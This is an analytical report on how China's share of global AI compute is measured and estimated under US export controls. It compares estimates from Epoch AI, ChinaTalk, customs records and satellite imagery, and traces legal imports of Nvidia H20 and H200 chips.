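# Projections of China's share of global AI compute through 2030 under export controls

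## How a country's share of AI compute is measured, and what the export controls restrict

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable of these chips to China, and it has also limited sales of the memory and machinery used to make them. China's share of the world total is a common measure of whether the policy is working, and analysts now project that share as far as 2030. No company or government publishes the figure, so analysts infer it from sales data, customs records, indictments and estimates of factory output. Their results differ partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

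The share is a fraction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, builds the top of it from four terms. Over the world total, they give:

**China's share = (D + L + S + R) / W**

D is the output of China's own chip designers, L is legal imports, S is smuggled chips, R is capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and W is the world's total AI compute.

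Counting R changes the estimate a great deal, because R was the largest of the four terms in ChinaTalk's count, at a bit over a third of the Chinese total. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) judges that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, an estimate that leaves out both covers little more than half of what Chinese companies can use.

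D is hard to define because "domestic" usually refers to a chip's designer, and the parts may come from abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, which found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. This reliance on foreign parts may explain why estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts it at about 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, and suggests that the department may have counted only chips produced entirely within China's supply chain.

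To calculate W, only D needs to be added to Nvidia's worldwide sales. Those sales already include every Nvidia chip that reached China legally, every smuggled one and every rented one, since somebody bought each of them. Estimators do not always add all of D. In February 2026, the dataset that You and colleagues maintain covered Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but no other Chinese designer. ChinaTalk counts the smaller Chinese designers in the numerator and takes its world total from Epoch AI. If that total omits them, the mismatch raises China's share by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, though it would matter more if those designers grew quickly.

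### Stock and flow

A country's share of AI compute can be a share of the stock, which is all the compute in place at a given date, or of the flow, which is the compute added in a year. For Nvidia and AMD, You and colleagues estimate the flow first. They split a company's quarterly revenue among its chip models, divide each part by the model's estimated price to get the number of chips, and multiply that number by the model's speed. They then add up the quarters since 2022 to get the stock.

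That sum covers everything sold since 2022, not just what is now running. The method doesn't subtract retired or broken chips, although You and colleagues think a chip probably lasts three to six years. It also counts a chip when the vendor records the sale, often to a server assembler, and the chip may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later.

The total stock of AI compute and the flow of new compute grow at different rates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

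When sales grow this fast, a country's share of the stock soon follows its share of new sales. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of everything ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). Suppose a country held 15% of the stock and received only 5% of the next year's new chips. Its share of the stock would fall to 9% that year (0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5%), even if it lost no chips.

### Owned, located or used

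A chip can be counted as Chinese because a Chinese company owns it, because it is located in China, or because a Chinese company uses it. Megaspeed is a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. According to Grunewald, it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which it meant to rent to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Any servers it rents to them count toward China's total by use, but not by ownership or location. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Those chips would be Chinese by ownership and use but American by location.

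Published datasets count compute by ownership, use or location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by ownership, and its China category covers chips that Epoch AI infers vendors sold to companies based in the People's Republic. It credits rented compute to the cloud company and leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese figure. A companion dataset, *AI Chip Users*, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, counts by use but covers the leading AI developers rather than whole countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts a collection of 500 large systems by the country where they are located. An explorer listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page since October 2026 also counts by location, using customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up.

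The best definition depends on the question. Measuring by use comes closest to showing what Chinese developers can train and run, but use is also the hardest to observe. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Location matters more if the concern is what China could keep using after a complete break with American suppliers.

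### What an AI chip consists of

In this report, "chip" means the finished package that a customer buys, though the word can also mean a single piece of processed silicon, which engineers call a die. A package holds one or more processor dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and feed it to the processor. Each HBM stack is a pile of memory dies. The processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, and joining them is called advanced packaging. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has one processor die and five HBM stacks, according to the think tank IFP. The newer Blackwell chips have two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

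Most forecasts of Chinese output rest on this anatomy. A chipmaker can finish only as many packages as its scarcest part allows, so the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Divide the supply of working processor dies by the number each chip needs.
2. Do the same for working HBM stacks.
3. Take the smaller result and multiply it by the fraction of packages that survive assembly.

Yield is the fraction that works at each step. It falls steeply as a die gets larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950.

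### The units

The crudest measure of a country's AI compute is the number of chips it has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. About 1.9 million of China's chips were H20s or similar models, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so those 1.9 million chips are equivalent to roughly 285,000 H100s. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in compute is wider than the chip counts suggest.

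Most estimators therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. For chips that do not support the 8-bit number format, such as the 910C, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

American regulations use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The rules restrict any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and restrict chips with high performance relative to their silicon area starting at 1,600. IFP's statement that the H100 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold is consistent with the 1,600 threshold. Multiplying by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slow, high-precision arithmetic on one scale, so for chips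 like the H100 the TPP ratio and the H100e figure are nearly the same.

Gigawatts of electrical power are a popular measure of compute because data-centre builders plan in them, but a figure can cover either the chips alone or the whole data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all the chips were H100s, at 700 watts each, 1.5 gigawatts would mean about 2.1 million chips if the figure covers only the chips, or 1.1 million if it covers the whole data centre. Power is also a poor way to compare chips of different quality, since newer designs do more arithmetic per watt.

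Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. It often limits how fast a language model can write an answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. Reading the prompt depends more on arithmetic speed. The H20 has ample bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models, despite its low score in H100e.

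A comparison of two current chips shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Huawei planned the Ascend 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, and the B300 is a recent Nvidia flagship. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI. The 8-bit rating for Nvidia is ChinaTalk's figure for the B300's predecessor, the B200, because the upgrade added memory and sped up 4-bit arithmetic but left 8-bit speed about the same.

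| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75× |
| 8-bit arithmetic (H100e) | about 0.5 | about 2.5 | about 5× |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 | 2× |
| 4-bit arithmetic per dollar (trillion operations per second) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4× |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes per second) | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

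The last two rows are uncertain because they assume prices of $20,000 for the Ascend, which has no authoritative price, and about $40,000 for the B300. All five rows use rated performance, and Epoch AI expects the gap to be wider in practice because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier. Like the gap between the chips, a country's share of compute depends on the unit of measurement, which can also distort growth. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

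### The export controls, and the terms they act on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The outline below lists each step and the term of the fraction it affects most directly.

| Date | What changed | Term |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts Nvidia's A100, H100 and similar chips, judging them by arithmetic speed and by how fast they exchange data with other chips. It also restricts tools for advanced chip factories. | L, D |
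| October 2023 | Stricter limits on arithmetic end sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China by slowing the links between chips. | L |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM. | D |
| January 2025 | Contract manufacturers must presume that an advanced processor die from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. | D |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308X need a licence. | L |
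| January 2026 | BIS begins to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had presumed denial. | L |
| November 2026 | Chips need a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. | R |

The limits on chipmaking tools and memory work more slowly than the limits on finished chips. Epoch AI judges that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot get beyond a process roughly equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. This limits both how many working dies SMIC can make and how fast each one is. The rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took longer to constrain production because Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign memory in the last months of 2024 and could keep building chips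 with it.

The terms are also not independent, because a restricted chip that reaches China anyway moves from L to S. ChinaTalk dates significant smuggling from 2024 because until late 2023 Chinese buyers could legally get the A800 and H800, which were barely worse than the originals. The incentive to smuggle grew when the H20 also became unavailable in 2025. A projection that removes legal imports and holds everything else fixed will probably be too low.

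BIS has little control over the denominator, the world's total AI compute (W). However, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the H200 policy requires evidence that exports to China will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. When the world's factories are running at full capacity, an H200 sold to China is one that another buyer does not get, so the sale raises the numerator, China's compute, without changing W.

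Renting compute abroad was a long-standing gap in the export controls. Epoch AI noted that before November 2026 the rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to restrictions on certain uses and to sanctions lists. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get round the chip controls. The rule took effect on 19 November and applies above 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. ChinaTalk's and Grunewald's figures for R both predate the rule.

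## Estimates of China's share at present

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5% to about 14%. Most describe the stock at the end of 2025, and they differ mainly in which chips they count. The lowest covers only chips that Chinese companies bought openly, while the highest adds smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

### What Chinese companies own

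Epoch AI's April 2026 ownership estimate starts with the chip sales that You and colleagues track. Epoch AI divides those chips among owners using financial disclosures, capital spending, outside analysts' estimates and its own study of the largest data centres. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, while Google alone held about a quarter, or around 5 million H100e. These figures imply about 20 million H100e worldwide, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million.

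China's share had been falling. Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the H20 began to require a licence, and Huawei became the country's largest source of compute, at least by rated speed. An earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave China 15% of the world's compute and the United States five times as much. Some of the gap between 15% and 5% probably reflects different definitions rather than a real decline.

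The 5% is best read as a minimum, because it omits smuggled and rented chips, as well as chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and China's other smaller designers. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling supplies the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies. That may well be right, but fewer chips could still noticeably raise a share this small.

The same ownership data give China a much higher share when measured by power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses gigawatts and gets 11.5%. The share is higher because Chinese-owned chips draw more power for the same computation. If they account for 5.5% of global AI compute and 11.5% of the power it uses, they draw about 2.2 times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world's chips.

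Europe 2031 acknowledges that gigawatts overstate China's share, and attributes this to less efficient Chinese hardware. That is only part of the explanation, because China's stock also includes about 1.5 million of Nvidia's slowed-down H20s. An H20 is rated at 400 watts, more than half the power of an H100, but can do only about 15% as much arithmetic. Europe 2031 uses gigawatts anyway because energy planners do, and because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which buy the same chips.

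### Where the chips ended up

Epoch AI's customs-based dataset, released in October 2026, measures where AI compute is located. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Customs records can be used to estimate China's share because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the trade starts there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dataset, adds that China's share is about 18% by number of chips. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

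This method can also pick up chips that a count of sales would assign to another country. If a company in Malaysia buys servers and quietly ships them on to China, the seller's accounts show a Malaysian customer, but Chinese customs may still record the arrival. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found some evidence that this happens. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate based on Chinese import records would include the $3.2 billion difference, and one based on Malaysian export records would not. Neither would include servers that smugglers fail to declare, or declare as something else, at both borders.

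The customs dataset is also the only one of these estimates that includes 2026 data. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, leaving 22% for all other countries, compared with 28% since 2022. China's share of the new compute probably fell too, although the drop could have come entirely from other countries.

### ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100e of compute (90% interval: 1.8 to 4.8 million), wherever it is and whoever owns it. ChinaTalk calls this about an eighth of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million, but the share is 14%, which is closer to a seventh, with an interval of 9% to 24%.

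That range looks too wide for a 90% interval. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range for each of its four components, and it appears to have added the four low ends to get 1.75 million and the four high ends to get 4.8 million. The true total would reach either end only if all four estimates missed badly in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, a 90% interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

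The ranges for smuggling and renting depend heavily on judgement, and a simulation can't correct for a bad guess about its inputs. After prosecutors alleged a $2.6 billion smuggling scheme, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude. The count also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

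### The estimate from workloads

The day after the count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different author, which starts from what Chinese AI services do instead of from chips. The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate the computing needed to run trained models for every use, including chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation and surveillance. This comes to 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
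2. Assume that chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, which means 431,000 H100e installed.
3. Estimate a year's training at 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes another 128,000 H100e.
4. Add the two to get about 558,000, then divide by 20%, the assumed share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. The result is 2.8 million.

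The training estimate starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The author raised that number by half to allow for underreporting, then extended it to other developers. For business use, the largest single item in running models, the author used 40% of an American figure that is itself partly a guess. The author is least confident in the estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

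But the last step affects the estimate far more than any of these. It multiplies the result so far by five, based on a 20% figure that comes from conversations and commonly quoted ranges. Using 10% would give 5.6 million H100e, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips, since it allows for inference chips being idle 45% of the time and training clusters being unused eight months a year. Average compute in operation is about 271,000 H100e, the sum of the 237,000 from the first step and 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

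The 20% could instead be the share of chips that have gone into service at all. That reading fits the arithmetic, but it implies that four out of five Chinese chips are in transit, in storage or waiting to be switched on, which is hard to believe when companies can't legally buy all the chips they want. Delivery delays wouldn't explain so many idle chips. Epoch AI's researchers assume a four-month lag between the sale of a Huawei chip and its deployment, which would leave about a fifth of the stock waiting if the stock doubled every year. In addition, more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count is rented, and companies have little reason to rent chips that aren't yet in service.

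The agreement between the two estimates is only weak confirmation. The numbers were reportedly not shared until both estimates were finished, and there is no reason to doubt this. But the workload method gives anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million when one input varies, so it would have agreed with almost any plausible count. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The workloads are more useful as a lower bound. If the guesses about demand are roughly right, Chinese companies need at least about 560,000 H100e, which even Epoch AI's ownership figure comfortably exceeds.

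The method is even worse at tracking growth. Assuming a fivefold rise in the use of trained models, ChinaTalk's formula gives 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than half of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Demand might grow that fast without enough chips to meet it.

### How the figures fit together

The table below uses ChinaTalk's components to go from the lowest estimate to the highest, starting with the chips that Epoch AI's ownership data cover and adding the rest one step at a time. The world total is 20 million H100e, which rises to 20.2 million when chips from the smaller Chinese designers are added. The 20 million already includes smuggled and rented chips.

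| Chips included | Added (million H100e) | Chinese total (million H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 | 1.16 | 5.8% |
| Smaller Chinese designers' chips | 0.20 | 1.37 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 1.82 | 9.0% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 | 2.85 | 14.1% |

The starting figure of 5.8% is slightly above Epoch AI's "just over 5%". Rounding in the world total could explain the difference, since a total of 22 million would lower the share to 5.3%.

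With the smaller designers and smuggled chips added, the table covers compute located in China, as the customs estimate does. ChinaTalk's components give a share of 9.0%. Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling, 660,000 H100e through 2025, raises the share to 10.0%, the same as the customs estimate. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because the customs estimate runs into 2026 and Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so the share could be anywhere from 8% to 15%. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues traced to China also suggest more smuggling than either median, though their figure dates from late 2026.

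ChinaTalk's total is about four percentage points higher than the customs estimate. Most of the difference is rented capacity, the addition supported by the least direct evidence.

The 11.5% estimate covers the same chips as the 5% estimate but measures them in gigawatts, so it isn't comparable with the 10% and 14% estimates. It falls between them by coincidence and supports neither. If all the chips in the table were measured in gigawatts, China's share would be about a fifth, assuming that smuggled and rented chips are as efficient as those in the rest of the world and that the smaller Chinese designers' chips are as inefficient as the rest of China's.

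The estimate of 14% of global AI compute is the most relevant to what Chinese developers could train and run at the end of 2025, but it is also the least reliable. The estimate that about 10% was physically in China is better supported.

Both estimates are now out of date. If the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 holds for the calendar year, the world total will be about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, and Chinese companies would need access to 7.3 million to keep a 14% share. They would have to add about 4.5 million in one year, more than one and a half times ChinaTalk's total count.

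### A check from satellite images

All these estimates depend on records of sales or trade, or on guesses about use. Satellite images give a partly separate check for one large site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the campus in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

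Chips aren't visible in satellite images, so Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the servers in each building could draw from the type, size and number of its cooling units. This works because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings, though almost identical to the others, have far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space. The four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fan blades were turning suggested that three of the four were already running.

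Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the three running buildings use 170 megawatts of their capacity, based on the reported share of occupied racks in the area, about 76%. To convert this power to compute, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

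The check is only partly independent, because the mix of chips comes from the same sales estimates it is meant to test, but it can still expose a large error. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had received about 11% of all the 910Cs sold. They think Huawei's data centre at Wuhu probably has as much compute as Horinger or slightly more. If Huawei had made only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, as the US Commerce Department said, the two sites together would hold about a year's output. That is possible, but it would leave little for Huawei's other customers, so the images fit better with Epoch AI's estimate of about 800,000.

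SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million H100e of compute. That is about 14 times as much as Horinger has, and roughly as much as Epoch AI credited to all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Horinger is growing slowly by comparison, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

In a broad search of Chinese data centres, Cottier and Bye found only two likely to match Horinger, Wuhu and a site in Ulanqab owned by the data-centre company VNET. ChinaTalk's total for chips located in China is equivalent to 22 Horingers. If that total is right, most of China's compute must be in smaller data centres, or in large ones that the search missed.

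Power use at the Horinger site also fits the result in gigawatts. Its servers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, excluding cooling and other overheads. The world average at the start of 2026 was about 1.5 kilowatts with those overheads included, based on Europe 2031's figure of about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres.

### The Chinese government's figure

The Chinese government has published a total of its own. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's count cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second. The figure as cited does not specify a number format, which matters because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit:

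- At 8 bits, an H100 is rated at 1.979 petaFLOPS, so the Chinese total would be about 800,000 H100e, or 4% of the world's.
- At 16 bits, an H100 is rated at about 0.99 petaFLOPS, so the total would be about 1.6 million H100e, or 8%.

The 16-bit reading is more likely because the other reading gives a total of 800,000 H100e, well below the 1.16 million in legal imports and Huawei chips alone. For that total to be right, about a third of those chips would have to be out of use or missing from the official count.

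Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had reached 363,000 petaFLOPS by August 2026. If that figure is for 8-bit computation, it equals about 183,000 H100e, and Horinger and the VNET site in Ulanqab would account for nearly 90% of it. That would leave very little for the region's other data centres, even though several of China's biggest technology companies are building there. If the figure is for 16-bit computation, the regional total in H100e doubles and the two sites make up less than half of it.

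If the national figure is also in 16-bit terms, it is about 12% below the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk's components give for chips located in China. Chips take months to go from sale to operation, which could easily explain a gap of that size. It is less clear whether the official total includes smuggled chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure would be 1.37 million, which would be below the official total.

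## Legal imports of American chips

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's AI compute, because the sellers are public companies that publish quarterly accounts. In its April 2026 count, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had legally bought just over 460,000 H100e of foreign chips, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. It is more confident in this figure than in any other part of the count. Future purchases are much harder to estimate because both governments have restricted the trade. The US government closed it in April 2025 and has reopened it twice since, and by late 2026 the Chinese government was the main obstacle.

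### What the sellers' accounts show

Dividing revenue by price, as You and colleagues do for the whole world, works for China only if the estimator knows how much revenue came from AI chips that went there. Nvidia reports sales by customers' billing location, which is a poor guide to where its chips go. Fortune (2025) reported that customers billed in China bought $2.8 billion of Nvidia products in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in that quarter, so the revenue must have come from other products or from chips bound for data centres elsewhere. Dividing the $2.8 billion by the price of an H20 would therefore count chips that China never received.

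Sales by model are more useful. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so an estimator can assign nearly all of them to Chinese buyers. The A100 sold all over the world, and China's part of those sales is largely a guess. ChinaTalk takes its quantities from Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | Sold without a licence until | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
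| AMD MI250X | October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 22,000 |
| **All** | | **1,966,000** | **0.24** | **463,000** |

The H800 was on sale for only about a year and makes up 6% of the chips, but it accounts for a quarter of the compute. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in the total to the A100. Other chips must add to the uncertainty too, because even if China had bought no A100s, the total would still be about 400,000 H100e, which is above the low end of the interval.

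The conversion for the MI308X looks wrong. At 0.66 H100e, the chip would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10,500, more than twice the 4,800 limit. AMD could not have sold such a chip to China without a licence. A chip just under the limit would count for 0.30 H100e, so the 32,500 chips should add at most about 10,000 H100e. The correction lowers ChinaTalk's total by only about 2.5%, but it would matter more if AMD began selling the chip in large numbers.

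### Why the H20 counts for so little

The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips in the table and just under half of the compute. The October 2023 rules limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed and kept its bandwidth. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. China's 1.5 million H20s are therefore equivalent to about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 1.8 million in memory bandwidth.

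Which figure is more accurate depends on how many requests a chip handles at once. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it uses them for every request in the batch. With 8-bit parameters, the chip performs about two operations per request for each byte it reads.

- The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (296 ÷ 4). Up to about 37 simultaneous requests, its processor is waiting for memory.
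- The H100 can do 591 (1,979 ÷ 3.35), so its processor is waiting for memory up to about 295 requests.

The H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100 when handling fewer than 37 requests at once. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 requests and is 6.7 times as fast at 295. Operators prefer large batches because they lower the cost of each answer, which favours the H100, but the chip must also read the stored text of each conversation from memory, which the H20 does faster. The H20 is poorly suited to training, which needs far more arithmetic for each byte read from memory.

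### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia applied in the summer of 2025 to resume H20 sales. According to Wccftech, the company said US officials had assured it of approval. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Late that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation for this arrangement, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

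Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of chips, between 1% and 2.5% of what it had thought possible three months earlier, even though Washington had agreed to the sales. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule covering the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). One H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, although it has more and faster memory.

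The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 and 4.8. Nvidia's B300, at roughly 39,600 and 8, is far over both limits. BIS reviews applications for qualifying chips case by case, subject to conditions:

- **Volume.** China may not import more than half the amount sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put this cap near 890,000 H200-equivalents, which implies American sales of about 1.8 million.
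- **Buyers.** The Chinese purchaser must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must verify each product's performance and security, BIS said in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).
- **Revenue.** The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so without the testing requirement they would have little reason to pass through America at all.

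The cap of 890,000 H100e is almost twice the total China had legally bought before. But if BIS applies the cap to each chip model separately, it will shrink as American buyers move from the H200 to newer chips.

### Licensed, shipped and accepted

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published the licence records for Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved total is within about 1% of CNAS's estimate of the cap, so BIS may have licensed roughly as much as its rule allows. The match could also be chance, because the total includes AMD chips and is measured in units, not compute.

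US records mark these export licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July 2026, even though more buyers had obtained licences.

In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running models, and might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American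 licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. For many that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November 2026 (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). One source said that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the past few months. The chips piled up despite strong demand. Sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

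On 17 November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

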